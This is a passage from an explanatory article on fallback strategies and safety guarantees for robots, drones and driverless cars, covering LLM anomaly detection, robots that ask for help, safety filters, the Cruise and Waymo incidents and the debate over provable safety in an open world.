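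They also flew a real quadrotor that had to land on a red box. To set K, they timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, so they set K to 4.3 seconds. The quadrotor flew at less than 1 m/s. When another drone was already on the red box, the quadrotor landed on a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard made it slow down and wait, and then it landed as planned. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, which would have required a much longer wait.

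A proof shows that, if the dynamics model is correct and the answer arrives within K, at least one recovery set always stays within reach and the drone gets to the chosen one in time. About one answer in twenty would arrive too late, and the proof doesn't establish that the answer is right. On written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the real flights, were 82% and 28%, so at that rate a drone would carry on as normal in almost one dangerous anomaly out of five.

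The study's car experiments tested only whether anomalies could be detected, not whether a car could then reach safety. Images from a driving simulator showed oddities such as a stop sign on a billboard. When given correct descriptions of the objects in view, the best anomaly detector recognised 95% of the anomalous images and raised false alarms on 5% of normal ones. With descriptions from an object detector, accuracy was at most 70%, partly because simulated images look unlike the photographs the object detector was trained on.

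Engineers still have to supply AESOP's recovery sets. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to find them. While the drone flies normally, the model searches the camera image for places that match a phrase such as "empty flat roofs", and the software stores their positions. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. The software later compares these dangers with descriptions of what is near the drone's possible paths.

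On a real drone, each of these queries took roughly 4 to 16 seconds, but the drone made them before any alarm. After an alarm, it needed 0.011 seconds for the safety check and 1.28 seconds on average to plan a path. In simulation, its plans were safer and succeeded more often than those of a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid such dangers on the way to a recovery goal.

The danger check depends on which model compares the descriptions. One model had a balanced accuracy of 97% on invented scenes for a boat but 73% on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. Another scored 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot's data. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that people still write the phrases and that the stored goals can't move, which rules out merging into a lane of traffic. The software tries one stored goal after another until it finds a safe path, but unlike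 AESOP, it does not restrict the drone's normal flight to keep a stored goal within reach.

### Asking a person

An instruction can be ambiguous even when the surroundings are clear. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should ask. In its method, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

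For example, the model might assign a probability of 50% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal bowl and 5% to each of the other options. With a threshold of 20%, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. With a threshold of 40%, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios in which someone has marked the correct action. It is low enough to keep the correct action among the remaining options as often as the user requires. For a task with several steps, each example's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step, so one threshold covers the whole task.

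Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities until they reach a chosen total.

| Task | Method | Task success | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
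| Sorting, target 75% | Uncalibrated | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, target 75% | Never asks | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, target 85% | Uncalibrated | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, target 85% | Never asks | 51% | never |

Asking questions roughly doubled the robot's success in the sorting task, although it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, which met the target, but completed only 76% because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can execute it. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, so it would not help if the person picked the metal bowl by mistake.

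Later work mostly tries to make the robot ask fewer or more useful questions. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, so that the model's confidence better matches actual success. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that it less often leaves more than one option. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates doubt caused by an unclear request from doubt caused by a missing skill, since clarifying the request does not help with a missing skill. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises the assumption that people always answer correctly and designs questions that are easier to answer. The set of remaining options is still a common starting point. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the size of this set as a statistical rule for when to seek help.

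Asking a person what to do is a complete fallback only if the robot is safe while it waits for the answer. A robot working at a table where nothing else moves can wait as long as the person likes. A drone or a car needs a safe place to wait, and an answer before that place stops being safe.

### Suggesting a safer goal

A robot that predicts it is likely to fail at a task can also suggest an alternative before it starts. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong and Bajcsy (2024) give the example of a robot that is asked for a mug on a high shelf and offers a cup from a lower one. Their method, SALT, applies the idea of a safety filter to goals instead of actions, and looks for an achievable goal close to the requested one.

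This requires a value that covers success as well as safety. For a fixed policy that pursues goal g from state x, it is

V(x, g) = max over t of min{ r(xₜ, g), min over s ≤ t of l(xₛ) }

Here xₜ is the state at time t, r is positive once the robot has reached the goal, and l is the safety margin, as before. (Jeong and Bajcsy use the opposite signs.) V is positive only if the robot reaches the goal without failing on the way. A route that ends half a metre inside the goal region but cuts 10 centimetres into a wall has a value of −0.1. If a route to a neighbouring goal also ends half a metre inside the region, and its closest approach to a wall is 30 centimetres, its value is 0.3, and SALT would suggest that goal instead.

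Both experiments were simulated. In the first, a vehicle had to drive through a narrow passage to any point along the far wall, although its policy had learned from demonstrations for only three of them. The learned value predicted the outcome correctly from about 95% of starting states. In the second, an arm had to pick up a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. The value was right in about 75% of these cases, though Jeong and Bajcsy deliberately tested it near its boundary, where errors are most likely.

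In a separate test in which the arm started from random states, SALT missed 48% of the attempts that would have failed and flagged 18% of those that would have succeeded. An ensemble of five policies, which flagged an attempt when the policies' actions disagreed, missed 16% of the would-be failures but flagged 49% of the would-be successes. SALT therefore interrupted the person less often but missed more failures. About one in six of the goals it approved would have failed, and its suggestions rely on the same value.

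A suggested substitute also has to be acceptable. Ten people from robotics laboratories stated which substitutes they would accept. SALT's output matched their answers more than 90% of the time for the vehicle, 94% for the red bowl and 100% for the brown one, but only 56% for the mug. Eight of the ten would not accept either bowl in place of the mug. These match rates include cases in which SALT approved the original request, so they overstate how acceptable its suggestions were.

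### Giving control back

When a filter returns control to the task policy, the robot may be in a position that the policy's training data did not cover. If all demonstrations of a task follow the same straight path and the filter pushes the arm around an obstacle, the cameras show the scene from new positions and the policy's next action may be useless.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real arm with two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter was a control barrier function that kept an ellipsoid around the gripper away from one around the obstacle. Every run without the filter included a collision, and no run with it did. Each entry in the table shows how often the robot completed the task in 20 runs, including runs with a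 collision.

| Policy and task | No filter | With filter | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Across both tasks, the filter reduced π0.5's successes from 15 of 40 to 2 of 40. GR00T N1.5's successes fell much less, and not at all in the sponge task, so the size of the effect depends on the policy.

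The last two columns show the remedy. Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations the same but varied the path, using either curved and sideways routes through free space or routes above and beside an obstacle. This gave the policy experience of the places where the filter pushed it. The varied demonstrations also helped with obstacles of a new size, type or position.

Varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. After training on varied paths through free space, π0.5 without the filter avoided collisions in 80% of runs of the sponge task, but in only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues also discuss braking along the path the policy intended, which keeps the robot in familiar states. This works when a person steps out of the way, but not when the obstacle stays in place.

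### Fallbacks on public roads

The example of a pedestrian thrown into the robot's lane by another car resembles a real crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits. In a recall filing the following month, Cruise said the car had tried to pull over because its software classified the crash as a side impact.

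The fallback of pulling over existed and was reachable, but it failed the third condition. Leaving the lane makes sense after a scrape along the door but is disastrous with a person under the car. The car had already stopped, which was safer, but it moved again because it misclassified the crash. A rule against moving again until it had located the pedestrian would have kept it stopped.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars added to the congestion by standing still at junctions. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that some answers came late.

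The first condition failed here because the fallback relied on human operators and there were too few of them. If five operators each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer ten requests a minute. If four requests a minute arrive on an ordinary day, hardly anyone waits. If 30 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 200 cars are left in the queue and the next one waits 20 minutes. An average help rate, such as the ones measured for KnowNo, doesn't show this problem, because a single cause can make the whole fleet ask for help at once. Waiting also partly failed the third condition. The passengers were probably safe in a stationary car, but a car that blocks a junction can hold up an ambulance.

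In the April 2026 flood, the Waymo car's fallback was to drive slowly, which is reasonable in fog but failed the third condition in deep water. Braking moderately from 40 mph, at 4 m/s², would have stopped the car in about 40 metres, so it could have stopped short of the water if it detected the flood at least that far ahead. The cars that stalled on flooded San Francisco streets later in 2026 had fewer options, because a car standing in rising water may be unsafe where it is and may no longer be able to drive out.

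## Can safety in an open world be proved?

Researchers use "guarantee" for at least four different claims about a robot. Each claim depends on an assumption about the world and gives no assurance of safety if that assumption is false.

| Claim | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from a model | The robot stops before the wall if it can brake at 3 m/s² or more | The motion stays within the model and its disturbance bound, the sensors report the state correctly, and the failure set includes every relevant hazard |
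| Probability from calibration data | The robot stops within 10.8 metres with 95% probability | New stops are exchangeable with the calibration stops |
| Guarantee for one component | An alarm detects 99% of unfamiliar objects | The alarm's own assumptions hold, and the robot can act safely once it goes off |
| Record of trials | The robot completes 50 runs without a failure | Later runs resemble the trials, and nobody changes the robot in between |

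The braking robot could have all four guarantees and still hit the wall on ice, for example if its alarm relies on camera images in which the ice is hard to see.

### An alarm that detects 99% of unfamiliar objects

A guarantee about an alarm for unfamiliar objects is easy to mistake for a guarantee about the whole robot. *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018) describes an alarm that Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, worked on with his team. An ordinary classifier assigns every object to one of the categories it was trained on, so it might label a kangaroo as a dog. The alarm instead gives each object an anomaly score. The score at which the alarm should sound is hard to choose because nobody has examples of every unfamiliar object.

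Dietterich's team uses a large unlabelled sample of the objects cars encounter, plus an estimate of what fraction are unfamiliar. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 objects and engineers estimate that 200 are unfamiliar. They know from labelled data that 3% of familiar objects score above the alarm's threshold, so 294 of the other 9,800 should. If 492 objects in the sample score above it, the remaining 198 must be unfamiliar. The alarm therefore detects 99% of the 200, and engineers can calculate this without labelling any unfamiliar objects.

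If the sample really contained 400 unfamiliar objects, the same count of 492 would include only about 204 of them, and the alarm would detect 51%. The guarantee therefore holds only if the estimate is not too low. It also covers only the kinds of object in the sample, so it would not cover a new kind of scooter that goes on sale next year.

The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If unfamiliar objects got the same scores as familiar ones, an alarm that detected 99% of unfamiliar objects would also go off for 99% of familiar ones, and the car would hardly move.

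The car also needs a safe response. If its fallback works after 90% of correct alarms, it detects and safely handles only 89% of unfamiliar objects. In Dietterich's example, a car meets a blanket of snow, and braking hard could cause a skid or a rear-end collision. He suggests removing energy from the system as a general rule, but does not claim this always works.

### Dietterich's argument

The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* presents safety proofs for cars as a realistic goal. It starts with known failure rates for components such as sensors and adds RSS, the driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed so that a car never causes an accident. Dietterich replied that this is standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards such as brake failure but is hard to extend to perception. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

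1. To act safely in a novel situation, a robot must recognise that the situation is novel.
2. To recognise novelty, it needs a representation, an internal description of what it senses, that separates the unknown from the known.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a representation will do this.
4. Therefore, nobody can prove that a robot is safe in an open world.

He adds that prediction has the same problem, because a car shares the road with toddlers, deer, kangaroos and people on new kinds of vehicle.

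The first premise is too strong. A robot that always assumes it can brake at only 1 m/s² is safe on ice, oil or wet leaves without having to recognise them, as long as each allows at least that much braking. But the less braking a robot assumes, the slower it has to drive. If it can see 30 metres ahead, it has to stay below 7.7 m/s when it assumes 1 m/s², whereas it can drive at 17.3 m/s when it assumes 5 m/s². Allowing for 0.1 m/s² would limit it to 2.4 m/s.

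However, slowing down doesn't prevent some hazards. A car can hit a stationary robot, and a slow robot can still enter an area closed off with caution tape if the tape isn't in its failure set. A designer could forbid the robot from approaching any object, but then it couldn't pick up a cup. The premise therefore holds for novelties that exceed the disturbance bound or are missing from the failure set.

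The second premise is nearly a logical truth. If two situations produce the same internal data, the robot can't respond to them differently except by chance. But the data can include more than camera images. The Hummingbird drone detected the fan from its own acceleration, and a robot that tests its brakes early can measure the effect of ice directly. Such checks can detect any cause that changes the robot's motion, even one nobody imagined. But they detect it only after the motion has changed, so they can't warn that a toddler is about to run into the road.

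Dietterich presents the third premise as a belief, not a theorem. His own alarm gives the premise some support, because the alarm's guarantee requires a representative sample and a limit on the share of unfamiliar objects. Without some such assumption, the next unfamiliar object could look exactly like a familiar one to the robot. Dietterich sees large pretrained vision models as a practical way to capture more of the world's variety, but expects no guarantee from them.

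Even with the first premise narrowed, the argument shows that nobody can prove a robot safe without assumptions about the world. A bridge's safety proof likewise assumes a maximum load. Dietterich accepts conditional proofs and suggests renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that follows if a stated list of assumptions holds. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the list. The post's proof also relies on assumptions about sensors and other drivers, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to ensure that those assumptions hold.

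It isn't always clear which of two safety guarantees assumes less. A proof for any floor that allows at least 1 m/s² assumes less than a proof for 3 m/s², but a calibrated margin is harder to compare with either. A margin calibrated on a floor that allows 2.9 m/s² is valid on that floor, where the 3 m/s² proof doesn't apply. If engineers instead calibrate the margin at 5 m/s² and someone later polishes the floor so that it allows only 3.5 m/s², the margin is no longer valid but the proof still applies.

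### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a more general programme of this kind. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components. A world model, which can be any description of how the system affects its surroundings, predicts what will happen. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the braking robot, the world model would be the braking equation with its range of frictions, the specification would be the rule against touching the wall, and the verifier would be the reachability solver.

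This definition allows for some of Dietterich's concerns. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them, as a worst-case controller does. The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, calculated over several world models.

For example, engineers might assign a probability of 90% to a floor that allows braking at 5 m/s², 9% to one that allows 3 m/s² and 1% to ice, which allows 1 m/s². A robot moving at 10 m/s that starts braking 17.7 metres from the wall will stop in time on the first two floors and crash on ice, so the calculated risk is 1%. If one in five winter runs is on ice, the true risk in winter is 20%. Any floor that the engineers left out adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is.

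The requirement to include every relevant effect moves Dietterich's problem from the robot to its designer. The robot no longer has to recognise a kangaroo, but the designer must specify a region large enough to cover anything that might jump into the road. Physics can help set these limits on motion, but it can't determine what a strip of tape means. Even so, an explicit world model lets an outside engineer see that the designers gave ice a probability of 1% and challenge that figure before the robot is in use.

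### What a clean record shows

A record of trials requires no world model, but it supports weaker conclusions than people often expect. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 runs, this chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so a perfect record rules out only failure rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence. For larger n, this limit is close to 3/n. The table assumes that each run takes five minutes, including the time to reset the scene.

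| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1¼ hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days, day and night |
| 3 million | one in a million | 29 years, day and night |

Most hardware studies fall in the first two rows. The uncertainty is just as large when some runs fail. In the experiment with the bag of Skittles, the robot spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs with the latent filter and 11 of 15 without it. These results are compatible with true spill rates of about 8% to 55% with the filter and about 45% to 92% without it. A direct comparison still suggests that the filter helped. A small hardware study can show that a method reduces failures without showing how often it fails. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, researchers would need about 1,100 runs with each method.

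The number of different situations matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a team tests a filter on five kinds of bag, ten times each, with no spills. If the filter always works with some kinds and always fails with others, the team has five observations instead of 50. Up to 45% of all kinds of bag could then cause a spill, and that figure assumes the team picked the five kinds at random.

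Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large robot fleet would take years to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a robot fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so this would take it almost three years. If the fleet did have fatal crashes, but 20% fewer per mile than human drivers, it would need almost seven billion miles, or 65 years at that pace, for a 50% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

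The software will not stay the same for that long, and a new release can add a fault that could not have shown up in the earlier miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The following month, it issued a release that led some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

### Safety as something to maintain

Dietterich recommends *Engineering a Safer World*, in which the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem for a whole organisation. On this view, a proof before launch is not enough, because conditions change afterwards. People have to monitor the robots in use, look for anomalies and near misses, find the causes and correct the design. New situations disturb this process, as do budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. According to Dietterich, Leveson documents that complex systems tend to become riskier over time for such reasons.

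Near misses can reveal a fault sooner than crashes because they are more common. Suppose a fleet that drives two million miles a week has one crash per ten million miles and one near miss per 100,000. If a faulty update doubles both rates, the expected number of crashes per week rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which nobody would notice for months. Near misses rise from 20 to 40, which would almost never happen by chance. This works only if the fault also causes near misses and the company records them. It also requires the early events to be mild, unlike the one in which the Cruise car dragged a woman.

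### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars' software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes inferred that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car to clear the path.

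A novelty detector would probably not have helped, because the bus was a familiar object and the cars had often stopped for one before. The fault came from how two sensible rules interacted after a change elsewhere in the software.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the last update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

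Outside pressure also played a part. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta, where a car had driven around the front of a bus near children getting off. The regulator inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been other cases. An NHTSA official later wrote to Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. This would have reduced the risk without a diagnosis, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

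The violations continued after the update. The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026 and appears in a preliminary report by US federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

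A formal rule that a car must remain stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out would have prevented the fault that Waymo repaired. It might not have prevented the January incident, because the rule works only if the car has correct information about the bus. In that incident, the car stopped and requested help from a human, as a cautious robot should, but the human gave it the wrong answer.

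Waymo told CBS News that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do, and that people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. These counts can't show which group performs better without the number of times each encountered a stopped bus.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.
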